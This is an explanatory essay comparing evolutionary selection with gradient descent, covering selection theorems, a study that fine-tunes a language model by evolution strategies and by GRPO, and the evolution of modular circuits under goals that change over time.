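# Evolutionary selection versus gradient descent as processes that fix internal structure

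## What selection theorems claim, and how evolution and gradient descent change a system

Evolution by natural selection and gradient descent both produce working systems without a designer who specifies the parts. Natural selection acts on populations of organisms over many generations. Gradient descent trains artificial neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In both processes, each small improvement is the starting point for the next, which greatly expands what a search can find. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, calculates how long it would take to find a given 23-letter phrase by spinning the wheels of a letter lock once a second. Fresh random guesses would take about $10^{25}$ years. If each correct letter is kept once it appears, the search takes about ten minutes.

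Biologists have long studied the internal structure of evolved systems. They know, for example, that many biological networks are modular (they divide into groups with many connections inside and few between) and that bacteria steer with the help of integral feedback, a form of control in which the correction grows with the accumulated past error. If trained networks reliably shared the structures found in evolved systems, researchers could predict what a network contains before looking inside it. Whether a trained network should have the same structure depends on why that structure evolved, and structures arise for different reasons.

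### Selection theorems

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and posts online as johnswentworth, gave the name "selection theorem" to the kind of result that would settle such questions. A selection theorem has the form "if a process keeps the systems that do well by criterion C across environments E, then the systems it keeps have property P", where P is a feature of their internal structure. The premises must specify the environments because a weakness that no environment exposes doesn't affect which systems are kept, and so can persist indefinitely.

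The Kelly criterion, a result about betting, is a compact example from *Some Existing Selection Theorems*. Bettors face a long series of independent bets and may stake anything up to their whole wealth each time. Those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth at every bet achieve the highest long-run growth rate, with probability 1. Suppose a bet pays even money and wins 60 percent of the time. A bettor who stakes a fraction $f$ of her wealth each time has a long-run growth rate of

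$$g(f) = 0.6\ln(1+f) + 0.4\ln(1-f),$$

which peaks at $f = 0.2$, where wealth grows by about 2 percent per bet. At $f = 0.5$ it shrinks by about 3 percent per bet. A bettor who maximises expected wealth stakes everything and is broke at the first loss. After a thousand rounds nearly all the money belongs to people who bet close to a fifth. The theorem gives no reason why anyone ought to care about the logarithm of wealth. It identifies who will be left.

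This does not yet predict internal structure, for two reasons. First, the winning bettor behaves as if she maximised log wealth, but she may just be following a rule of thumb such as "always bet a fifth". Most of the classical selection theorems likewise constrain what a system does but not how it works inside. Second, a proof that a better strategy exists does not guarantee that a given process will find it. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* makes it an explicit condition that the process can find such a strategy.

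Wentworth hoped to close the first gap by way of the second. In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), he looked to the study of "broad and robust" optima for the key results. An optimum is broad if small changes to the system reduce performance only a little, and robust if the same holds for small changes to the environment. He argued that natural selection and gradient descent both move in small steps, so neither can reach a superb design surrounded only by bad ones. If modularity makes optima broad, as he argued, then it should appear in evolved and trained systems for the same reason. He described the arguments from broad optima to modularity as hand-wavy. They also assume that "small step" means much the same thing in both processes.

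### One generation of evolution

Each member of an evolving population has a genotype, the inherited description written in its DNA. Development turns the genotype into a phenotype, the organism with its body and behaviour. The environment acts on the phenotype, so some individuals die early and others leave many offspring. An individual's fitness is the expected number of offspring for its phenotype. A fitness landscape maps every possible genotype to its fitness.

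The parents then pass on copies of their genotypes with errors, called mutations. In *Evidence for a transgenerational mutational signature from ionizing radiation exposure in humans*, three groups of families averaged between 65 and 73 isolated new mutations per child, and the number rose by one or two with each year of the father's age. In sexual species, recombination also shuffles the two parents' genotypes, so a gene variant appears alongside different variants every generation.

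Selection follows whenever three conditions hold, which Arthur quotes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ in phenotype, different phenotypes survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in fitness. For a single variant with frequency $p$ and fitness advantage $s$, the change in one generation is

$$\Delta p = \frac{s\,p(1-p)}{1+sp}.$$

A variant with a 1 percent fitness advantage gains about a quarter of a percentage point per generation when half the population carries it, but only a thousandth of a percentage point when one in a thousand carries it.

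The formula describes what happens on average. Real populations are finite, so gene frequencies also rise and fall by chance, which is called genetic drift. A new mutation begins as a single copy, and by a classical approximation, one with a 1 percent advantage has only about a 2 percent chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise, it is lost by chance. Drift can also spread a useless variant to every member of a population. Arthur does not count this as selection, because neutral phenotypes all have the same probability of reproducing, even if they leave different numbers of offspring. Some features of an evolved organism are therefore not products of selection.

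### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent works on one model. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs lie from the desired ones, and loss as a function of the weights forms a loss landscape, in effect a fitness landscape turned upside down. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased. Then every weight moves at once:

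$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the length of the step. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that each entry of the gradient is calculated as if the other weights stayed fixed, so the combined step often overshoots and later steps have to correct it.

Computing the loss on all the data at every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a random sample, called a minibatch. The minibatch's gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient on all the data. Adam, a widely used variant, also rescales each weight's step according to the history of that weight's gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such rescaling can change which solution training reaches, as well as how fast it gets there.

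Arthur classes gradient descent as a kind of selection, though he raises the objection that its variation is not random, because the gradient biases it towards improvement. He thinks including it does little harm, and compares it to selective breeding. He may well be right for a general theory of how adaptation is possible. Evolution and gradient descent also have close formal links, and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes a step of either process with one equation. But two processes can fit the same equation and still settle on different solutions, because the terms in the equation take different values.

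Five differences matter for the cases that follow.

| | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | A population of differing individuals | One model |
| What changes | A genotype, from which a phenotype develops | The weights themselves |
| Signal | One score per individual | One number per weight |
| Mixing | Recombination, in sexual species | None |
| Conditions | An environment that changes | Usually a fixed body of data |

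The largest difference between evolution and gradient descent is probably how much feedback each gives about individual parts of a system. If a mouse has dozens of new mutations, its number of offspring does not show which of them helped. Recombination slowly separates their effects by placing each variant in many combinations. In a network with a billion weights, gradient descent computes a separate correction for each weight at every step.

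The second row needs a qualification. *Selection for selectability*, a 2026 post on evolution and deep learning, compares two chains: a genome goes through development to become a phenotype that the environment scores, and parameters go through an architecture to become behaviour that the loss scores. The parallel is useful but incomplete. Genes also encode development, so a mutation can change how later mutations affect the body, whereas engineers normally fix a network's architecture before training. Something similar still happens within the network, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others, which change throughout training.

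The table classifies processes by their features, whatever their names, and does not strictly divide nature from machines. For example, evolution strategies train networks by scoring randomly perturbed copies, but their updates approximate gradient descent, according to *A Unified Perspective on Optimization in Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2025).

### Three sources of structure

A network with two weights in a row turns an input $x$ into $w_1w_2x$. If the task is to output $4x$, the weights 2 and 2 solve it perfectly, as do 1 and 4, or −8 and −½. All the perfect solutions form a neutral set, which is a set of settings (or genotypes) with the same function.

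Every perfect solution has a product of 4. This is task-required structure, meaning that any system that performs the task to the stated standard must have it, whatever process made the system.

If we now train the network by gradient descent from starting weights of 0.1 and 0.3, with the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-4)^2$, the gradient has the entries $(w_1w_2-4)\,w_2$ and $(w_1w_2-4)\,w_1$. If the steps are small, $w_1^2$ and $w_2^2$ therefore grow at the same rate, and the difference between them stays at its initial value of −0.08. Training ends with the weights almost equal, at about 1.99 and 2.01. This near-equality is process-favoured structure, which the task does not require but a particular search process tends to reach.

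Whether mutation and selection also balance the weights depends on how the size of a typical mutation varies with the size of the weight. If each mutation changes each weight by a small random percentage, selection has no effect on the ratio of the weights, because performance depends only on their product. The ratio drifts around its starting value of one to three. A typical run ends with weights near 1.15 and 3.46, and this unbalanced network works as well as a balanced one. If each mutation instead adds a small random amount, regardless of the weight's size, the successful mutations point, on average, in the direction of the gradient. While performance is still improving, the weights then even out much as they do under gradient descent.

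The signs of the final weights depend on the starting weights. From −0.1 and −0.3, gradient descent ends near −1.99 and −2.01. If the starting weights are drawn at random from a distribution centred on zero, the final weights are equally likely to be both positive or both negative. Structure of this sort is incidental, meaning that it results from chance, history or a side effect of the search and does not improve performance. There is no reason to expect the same incidental structure even in a second run of the same process.

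For realistic tasks it is much harder to show that a structure is required, but a few proofs exist. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue goals with many steps. They proved that if an agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent, its choices determine a model of its environment, that is, an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Say that it must commit in advance either to at most $k$ successes in 100 attempts at some action, or to more than $k$. If the true chance of success is 0.3, the best choice is "more than $k$" up to $k = 29$ and "at most $k$" from 30 on. Anyone who finds the point where the agent switches can read off the probability. For goals of up to $n$ steps and a failure rate $\delta$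 relative to the best agent, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

which comes to just under 0.07 for $P = 0.3$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent came about, so it applies to an evolved animal as much as to a trained network, provided that its assumptions hold. These are fairly strong, since the environment must be finite, have fixed rules and be fully observable to the agent. Nayebi (2026) weakened several of them in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requiring good average performance instead of a guarantee on every goal and showing that an agent with only partial observations needs a predictive memory. Both papers also identify limits to the requirement. Richens and colleagues showed that an agent can pursue immediate outcomes perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities, and Nayebi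 observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its tasks never test. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also requires only that the agent contain the information in a world model, which could occupy a separate part of a network or be spread across all of it.

Process-favoured structure is easier to find by experiment. In *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks*, Tkachenko, Mognetti and Maslov (2025) simulated a mixture of molecules that bind in pairs and sort chemical inputs into three classes. They trained the same network on the same inputs 20 times by gradient descent and 20 times by a simple form of evolution, in which the best mutant of each round became the parent of the next. Gradient descent performed slightly better, but the networks differed more in their internal structure than in their performance. Five of the strongest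 bonds recurred in most of the gradient-descent runs, compared with two in the evolved runs, and no two runs of either kind gave the same network. Gradient descent also raised the concentration of the hidden molecules (those that are neither input nor output) to the permitted maximum every time, while evolution never did.

The task cannot require that maximum, since the evolved networks did nearly as well without it. Someone who examined only the 20 gradient-descent runs would have seen it in every run and might easily have concluded that the task required it. The recurring bonds are harder to classify. A bond that appeared in every run of both kinds would be a good candidate for structure the task requires, but this would not be proof, because two search processes can share a bias. The simulated evolution was also simpler than biological evolution, with a single parent per round and no recombination.

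Gradient descent also takes different forms. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a set of handwritten digits in sequence, using SGD, a variant of Adam, and Shampoo, which accounts for how weights affect one another. All three started from the same weights, but Shampoo produced an internal representation that occupied fewer dimensions, and the network forgot less of the earlier versions. They present the experiment more as an illustration of their argument than as a finding. Still, if changing the optimiser is enough to change a network's internal structure, some findings will not transfer even from one trained network to another.

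## One language model fine-tuned by random mutation and by gradients

Population genetics has had its own version of gradient ascent since the 1970s, when the biologist Russell Lande worked out how a population's average traits respond to selection. Write $\bar z$ for the list of mean traits and $\bar W$ for mean fitness. In one generation the means change by

$$\Delta\bar z = G\,\nabla\ln\bar W.$$

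The gradient is the direction of trait change that would raise log mean fitness fastest. The matrix $G$ has the heritable variance of each trait on its diagonal and the covariances between traits elsewhere. As Grimmer points out in *Direct From Darwin* (2026), multiplying the gradient by $G$ to get the change in traits is already gradient ascent, with $G$ in place of the learning rate.

Suppose that selection in a bird population favours longer beaks and, half as strongly, shallower ones, but that the genes that lengthen a beak also tend to deepen it. In standardised units, the response might be

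$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Beaks get deeper even though selection favours shallower ones. Log mean fitness still rises by about 0.45, compared with 1.25 if the traits were uncorrelated. The extra depth is incidental structure and has no function for a biologist to find. Plain gradient descent replaces $G$ with a single number, so each weight moves only according to its own gradient and this side effect cannot occur. It can occur with optimisers such as Shampoo, whose matrices have off-diagonal entries.

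### From random mutations to gradients

Lande's equation describes the average of a population, but a single network can also follow the gradient by mutation alone. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020). Their procedure adds an independent random number with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight. If the loss $U$ falls, the mutation stays. If the loss rises by $\Delta U$, the mutation stays with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta U}$, and otherwise the network reverts to its old weights. Physicists call this the Metropolis rule. A larger $\beta$ makes mutations that raise the loss less likely to stay.

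The proof is short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mutation and $g$ the gradient of the loss. For small mutations, $\Delta U$ is close to $\varepsilon\cdot g$, so a harmful mutation stays with probability of about $1-\beta\,\varepsilon\cdot g$. If every mutation stayed, the average movement would be zero. The only net movement therefore comes from the harmful mutations that the rule rejects:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\,(\varepsilon\cdot g)\ \text{where}\ \varepsilon\cdot g>0\big].$$

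Reversing the sign of $\varepsilon$ leaves the product $\varepsilon(\varepsilon\cdot g)$ unchanged. The harmful half of the mutations thus contributes exactly half of the full average, which is $\sigma^2 g$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta x] = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,g,$$

or gradient descent with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$. If the rule rejects every harmful mutation, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

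Each weight also moves randomly around this average, with variance $\sigma^2$ per step. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $\beta=10$, a weight whose gradient is 1 moves by 0.0005 per step on average and by about 0.01 at random, which is 20 times as much. The noise cancels when averaged over many runs, but any actual network comes from one run.

The proof also leaves out much of what biologists mean by evolution, including competition within a population and recombination, because it covers only one individual. The match is exact only as mutations become vanishingly small, although Whitelam and colleagues also found it in simulations with mutations of finite size. They say that more complicated schemes, such as those that change a network's wiring, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

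Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, started from population genetics instead of physics. In the Gillespie–Orr model of adaptation, mutations are so rare and selection so strong that each mutation spreads or disappears before the next one arrives. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes one at a time and keeps the best one. As the number of tries grows without limit, the best change converges to the SGD step, provided the loss is smooth and the steps are small.

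That limit is far from practical, since even a network of 100 weights would need an unrealistic number of tries to come within 30 degrees of the gradient. Yet Kucharavy and colleagues trained a network of nearly 10,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits with only 20 tries per step. It passed 60 percent accuracy after 800 steps, which is poor for this task but far above guessing. They attribute this to the many directions of improvement in a large network and to the scatter in SGD's own steps. Gradients from different minibatches of four images typically lay about 80 degrees apart.

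Grimmer objects that the Metropolis rule models genetic drift as heat, which has no biological meaning. He derives the noise from a large asexual population by following one lineage within it. The lineage's genetic variance $V$ serves as its learning rate. To keep $V$ at a chosen value, the modeller follows only a random part of the lineage each generation, and that random choice is the drift. Its variance $W$ must satisfy

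$$W_g = \mu^2 I - (V_{g+1}-V_g),$$

where $\mu^2$ is the variance that mutation adds per generation. With a constant learning rate the drift equals the mutational variance, and lowering the learning rate adds more. Once this noise is included, SGD and many more elaborate optimisers become valid simulations of asexual evolution, some after small adjustments. Adam does not, because its momentum keeps weights moving in their earlier direction even where the gradient is zero, and a population has no such inertia. Sexual populations are outside the derivation.

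So each version of the link between evolution and gradient descent holds only in a limit or with added noise. Ordinary SGD is also noisy, but its noise comes from the gradient. If a weight affects no example's loss, its gradient is zero in every minibatch, so SGD leaves it at its starting value, whereas mutation changes it at random.

### The comparison

Large language models have billions of weights, so fine-tuning can change them in many different ways. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) fine-tuned the same model, Qwen3-4B, once by random mutation and once by gradients. Both methods used only a score for each answer, with no worked examples.

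The first method was evolution strategies (ES), in a version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues introduced in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025). Each step creates $N=30$ copies of the model, adds random noise to every weight of each copy, and scores the copies on the training problems. It then moves the original model by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$ before scaling, and $Z_i$ is the copy's score in standard deviations above or below the group's average. The step size $\alpha$ was 0.00075.

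The second was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a standard form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight answers to each question, and gradient steps make the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The random variation is therefore in the answers, rather than in the weights as with ES.

There were four tasks with 200 training problems each: Countdown (combine given numbers to reach a target), mathematics, chemistry questions, and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage). These are the accuracies, in percent, after training on one task alone:

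| Model | Countdown | Mathematics | Chemistry | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 83.7 |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 68.8 | 74.9 | 86.6 |
| ES, 100 steps | 75.1 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 87.2 |
| ES, 300 steps | 78.6 | 74.0 | 76.5 | 88.1 |

ES used about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO at 100 steps and 11 times as much at 300, and the two matched only roughly in accuracy. When Hoy and colleagues trained on the four tasks in sequence with three random seeds, GRPO averaged 64.5 percent on chemistry just after training on it, with a standard deviation of 7.3, while ES averaged 74.9 percent with a standard deviation of 1.0.

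The weights differed far more than the scores. After the first task, the straight-line distance from the original model, measured over all weights, was 87.28 for the ES model and 1.00 for the GRPO model. GRPO left 88 percent of the weights practically unchanged (within 0.00001 of their old values), compared with 3.8 percent for ES. The stable rank of the changes, which is roughly the number of independent directions a change to a weight matrix is spread over, averaged about 1,100 for ES and 60 for GRPO. The two updates were almost perpendicular.

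ES also disturbed the model's behaviour on other tasks more than GRPO did. Hoy and colleagues measured this with KL divergence, which is zero if two models assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as those probabilities diverge. The average shift on untrained tasks was 0.53 times the shift on the trained task under ES, and 0.23 times under GRPO. The ES figure has a standard deviation of 0.41 over three seeds, so the size of the gap is quite uncertain.

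Even so, the straight line between the two models' weights crosses no region of poor performance. Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of weights in proportions of 25, 50 and 75 percent, and each mixture scored close to or above the corresponding weighted average of the two models' scores.

### Random drift of the weights

Nearly all of the distance that ES covers follows from a simple calculation. Suppose that no weight has any effect on the score. The scores $Z_i$ then have nothing to do with the noise $\varepsilon_i$, and the change in a single weight is $\alpha/N$ times a sum of $N$ random terms. Each term has variance 1 on average, because the scores are standardised, so the change has variance $\alpha^2/N$. Separate steps are independent and their variances add. For $d$ weights and $T$ steps, the expected squared distance is

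$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}.$$

With $\alpha=0.00075$, $T=100$, $d$ of about 4 billion and $N=30$, this is about 7,500, and the distance is its square root, about 87. The formula contains no constant that anyone fitted to the data. It holds up through all four tasks, at 100 steps each:

| After task | Predicted distance | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
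| 2 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 4 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

In longer runs of 500 steps, the growth in squared distance stayed within 4 percent of the prediction for both Qwen and a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The clear exceptions were the normalisation layers, which rescale signals between other layers and contain very few of the weights. Such departures may show where the task does constrain the network.

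A model can learn even though it moves almost entirely at random. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, analysed an idealised case in which the reward is linear and the scores contain no noise. Each step then moves the model a distance $\alpha$ up the gradient and about $\alpha\sqrt{d/N}$ sideways. For the Qwen model, the sideways movement is about 11,600 times larger. But the movements up the gradient all point the same way, so they add up in proportion to the number of steps. The sideways movements partly cancel and grow only with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 steps the ratio has fallen to about 1,160. Most of the sideways movement also doesn't harm performance on the task, because it runs along directions in which the score is flat.

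*Hyper-ES* (2026) starts from the same geometry and concludes that direct ES is ineffective and unstable in models of this size. The accuracies above count against the claim that it is ineffective, since a tiny share of useful movement can be enough.

The density and high rank of the ES update are incidental. They result from the random walk produced by how ES samples its noise, and GRPO reached similar scores without them. Genetic drift in a finite population is the biological counterpart. In both cases, the amount that a gene or weight changes does not reliably show how much the change matters.

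### Forgetting

The first two studies of whether the drift is harmless outside the task reached conflicting conclusions. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model to give shorter answers. At nearly the same reward, the ES model's KL divergence from the original was 0.81, compared with 1.59 for GRPO, even though GRPO's training penalized divergence and ES's did not. They took the low divergence to mean that the model had probably kept its earlier abilities.

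Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tested whether a model keeps an earlier ability while it learns a new task. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown and measured its accuracy during training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to roughly 10 percent below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed level. Abdi and colleagues attributed the difference to ES having moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO. They tested only one small model and one earlier ability.

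Some of the disagreement is about what to measure and when. In the experiments of Hoy and colleagues, ES shifted the model's outputs on the first task less than GRPO did, much as Qiu and colleagues had found. By the end of the fourth task, the ES model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3. But on a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. ES clearly damaged performance on earlier tasks when it ran for 300 steps per task, and did much less harm at 100 steps.

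The cause of these losses is still in dispute. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that models kept most of their other abilities under suitable training settings, even when their weights had drifted a long way. They think the earlier losses came from overfitting to small training sets. But overfitting can't fully explain the losses, because Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights in purely random directions and saw damage to other abilities much like the damage along the ES direction. A random direction contains no information about the training problems and so cannot overfit them, which means that drift alone can do harm if it goes far enough.

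Distance does not fully explain the forgetting either, because GRPO's direction did more damage per unit of distance than a random one. A larger ES population would help separate the two causes. Four times as many copies would halve the drift and leave the training problems unchanged. If forgetting then fell sharply at the same task accuracy, drift would be the main cause.

### Whether gradient descent is selection

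Arthur counts gradient descent as a kind of selection, and the correspondence proofs seem to support him. The usual objection is that gradient descent has no pool of candidates that compete and are accepted or rejected. A defender can reply that it selects among all the possible small changes to the model. But this uses "selection" loosely, because the program calculates the best direction using calculus, and nobody builds or tests the networks that the other changes would produce.

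ES has a population, random variation and a score for each member, which makes it look like an easier case, but Dailey and colleagues found that it can improve a model even when every offspring is worse than the parent. They trained 7-billion-weight models on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, with 30 offspring per step. Early in training, a fair share of the offspring beat the parent. Later almost none did, but the parent kept improving.

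This is possible because in a space with billions of dimensions all the offspring lie at almost the same distance from the parent. Once the model is fairly good, moving that far in any random direction lowers its score by about the same amount. Standardising the scores removes this shared drop and leaves the difference between offspring that moved slightly up the gradient and those that moved slightly down it. The average of the noise, weighted by these differences, gives a useful step. This step is much shorter than the distance to any offspring, so the parent avoids most of the drop in score.

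Dailey and colleagues then tried real selection, moving the parent a short way towards the best of the 30 offspring at each step. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. Kucharavy and colleagues had predicted that averaging would be counterproductive because directions of improvement are usually unrelated to one another, but that prediction failed, at least in these language models.

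A rule that keeps the best offspring and discards the rest would have stalled at the stage when every offspring was worse than the parent. ES in this form estimates a slope from a population and then discards all of its members. It is closer to Lande's equation, which also follows an average, than to the survival of particular variants. Calling it selection is harmless as long as nobody assumes that a successful variant survived.

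Whether a selection theorem applies to a training process depends more on the theorem's premises than on what the process is called. The world-model theorem of Richens and colleagues holds regardless of how an agent arose. But an argument that depends on rival variants coexisting, or on a rare variant spreading, does not apply to gradient descent or to this version of ES.

### Similar scores and internal mechanisms

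The two Qwen models could work in the same way inside even though their weights are far apart. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same output whether the weights are 2 and 2 or 1 and 4. Most of the distance between the Qwen models lies in directions that hardly affect the task. Ba and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they discarded most of the ES changes, keeping only the larger ones, and the model retained its gains on the task. So the dense ES update may contain a sparse useful part, which counting the changed weights would not reveal.

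This useful part may not be the same as GRPO's. Hoy and colleagues treat the ES update as a shared useful component plus a random walk. If ES had made all of GRPO's change and then added noise, the cosine of the angle between the two updates would be about 1/87, or 0.011. The measured value is around 0.0001, which means ES moved less than 1% as far as GRPO did in the direction of GRPO's update. Either ES improved the model largely through other weights, or most of GRPO's small update was also irrelevant to the task. The published measurements don't show which.

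Mixtures of the two models' weights along the straight path between them still solve the problems, but this is limited evidence that the models share a mechanism. Two different mechanisms that don't interfere with each other could produce the same result, particularly when each adds only a small correction to an already competent model.

Some evidence also suggests that the methods change behaviour differently. Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO with equal compute and allowed the models several attempts at each problem. GRPO had larger average gains on the first attempt, but with 16 or 32 attempts the ES models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer. After training on school-level mathematics, the GRPO models did worse than the model before fine-tuning at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. GRPO appears to concentrate the model on fewer ways of answering,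 which single-attempt accuracy doesn't reveal.

To test the computation directly, researchers could disable the same component in both models and compare the errors, or copy one model's internal activity into the other partway through a problem and check whether the answer stays the same. Hoy and colleagues measured weights and outputs but not the steps in between.

Even if the two fine-tuned models had identical internal structures, that would be little evidence about whether evolution and gradient descent build the same structures. Both methods started from the same model, whose internal structure gradient descent had already built in its original training. Fine-tuning raised the model's BoolQ score from about 84 percent to 87 or 88 percent. Any mechanism the two final models share may be one that neither method needed to change.

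## Modular circuits evolved under changing goals

Simulations that start from random networks avoid the problem of inherited structure, and biologists have long used them to study modularity. Organisms consist of parts that work almost independently, from organs down to sections of single proteins, but simulated evolution nearly always produces non-modular networks. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explain that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually perform slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because so many mutations connect one module to another that one of them nearly always raises fitness.

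Biological evolution must therefore include some factor that these simulations lack. The two leading candidates are goals that change over time and a fitness penalty for connections. In either case, there is little reason to expect modules in a trained network unless its training includes the same factor or a substitute for it.

### Goals that share subgoals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon argued for changing goals in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved circuits of NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. The first goal was to compute

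$$(x \text{ XOR } y)\ \text{AND}\ (w \text{ XOR } z),$$

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. In some runs this goal stayed fixed. In others, every 20 generations, it switched between this and

$$(x \text{ XOR } y)\ \text{OR}\ (w \text{ XOR } z).$$

The goals differ only in the last operation and share two subgoals, the XORs. Goals related in this way are called modularly varying goals.

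Under the fixed goal, evolution typically produced a compact circuit of 10 gates with no clear modules. Under changing goals, it typically produced a circuit of 11 gates in three modules. Two modules computed the XORs, and the third computed AND or OR, depending on the current goal. After each switch, mutations that rewired the circuit for the new goal spread quickly through the population. Goals that changed at random, without shared subgoals, usually produced neither modules nor good solutions.

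Kashtan and Alon also evolved small neural networks with an artificial retina, four pixels wide and two high. Certain patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and certain patterns on the right half as a right object. Under a fixed goal, the networks again evolved a tangled structure. When the goal alternated between reporting whether both objects were present and reporting whether at least one was, they evolved one module for each side and a small final part that combined the modules' outputs.

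### The Q score

To compare such networks, Kashtan and Alon used a standard measure of modularity. For a given division of a network into modules,

$$Q=\sum_s\left[\frac{l_s}{L}-\left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right],$$

where $L$ is the number of connections in the network, $l_s$ is the number inside module $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of connection ends at the nodes of module $s$. The first term is the share of connections that lie inside the module. The second is the share we would expect there if the ends were joined at random. A program searches for the division with the highest $Q$, and that value is the network's score.

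Two triangles joined by a single connection form a network with 7 connections, and so 14 ends. Each triangle has 3 connections inside it and 7 of the ends. With each triangle as a module, $Q$ is $2\,(3/7-1/4)$, or about 0.36, compared with 0 when the whole network is one module.

Random networks also score above zero, because some division always fits their accidental clumps. Kashtan and Alon corrected for this with

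$$Q_m=\frac{Q-Q_{\text{rand}}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\text{rand}}},$$

where $Q_{\text{rand}}$ is the average score of randomly rewired versions of the network and $Q_{\max}$ is the highest score possible with the same number of connections at each node. Raw scores from different kinds of network are hard to compare. Livingston, Bernatskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Modularity and sparsity*, cite values of 0.15 for the nervous system of a roundworm and 0.26 for the human brain. Simulated networks that biologists regard as tangled can score 0.18.

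$Q$ also doesn't measure what passes along the connections. If two connections between modules always cancel each other out, the modules exchange nothing, but both connections still lower $Q$.

### Speed and nearby solutions

Changing goals also made evolution faster. In simulations of logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as $T^{0.7}$, where $T$ is the number of generations needed under a fixed goal. A goal that takes ten times as long as another under fixed conditions therefore takes only about twice as long under changing ones.

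The proposed mechanism is that after each switch, the lineages that adapt first leave the most offspring. Over many switches, the population settles where solutions to all the goals are a few mutations apart (that is, where the goals' neutral sets come close together). In the retina task, suppose each module outputs +1 if it detects its object and −1 if it doesn't. The two outputs sum to 2 when both objects are present, 0 when one is, and −2 when neither is. An output unit that fires when the sum exceeds 1 computes "and", and one that fires when it exceeds −1 computes "or". If a mutation can raise or lower this threshold by 1, two mutations change "and" into "or", or the reverse. In a non-modular network, the same change might require new values for dozens of weights.

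Kashtan and others suggested that switching goals may also help populations escape local fitness peaks, an idea reviewed in *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012).

This mechanism selects directly for closeness between solutions. A non-modular network whose "and" and "or" versions were two mutations apart would do just as well as a modular one. The argument for modularity therefore also depends on the premise that most networks with nearby solutions are modular.

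### A model with an exact solution

Kashtan and colleagues then built a model simple enough to solve exactly. The evolving system is a matrix $A$ that turns an input $v$ into an output $Av$. A goal is a set of inputs, the columns of a matrix $V$, together with the desired outputs, the columns of $U$. Fitness is

$$F(A)=F_0-\|AV-U\|^2-\varepsilon\|A\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The last term is a small cost for building the system.

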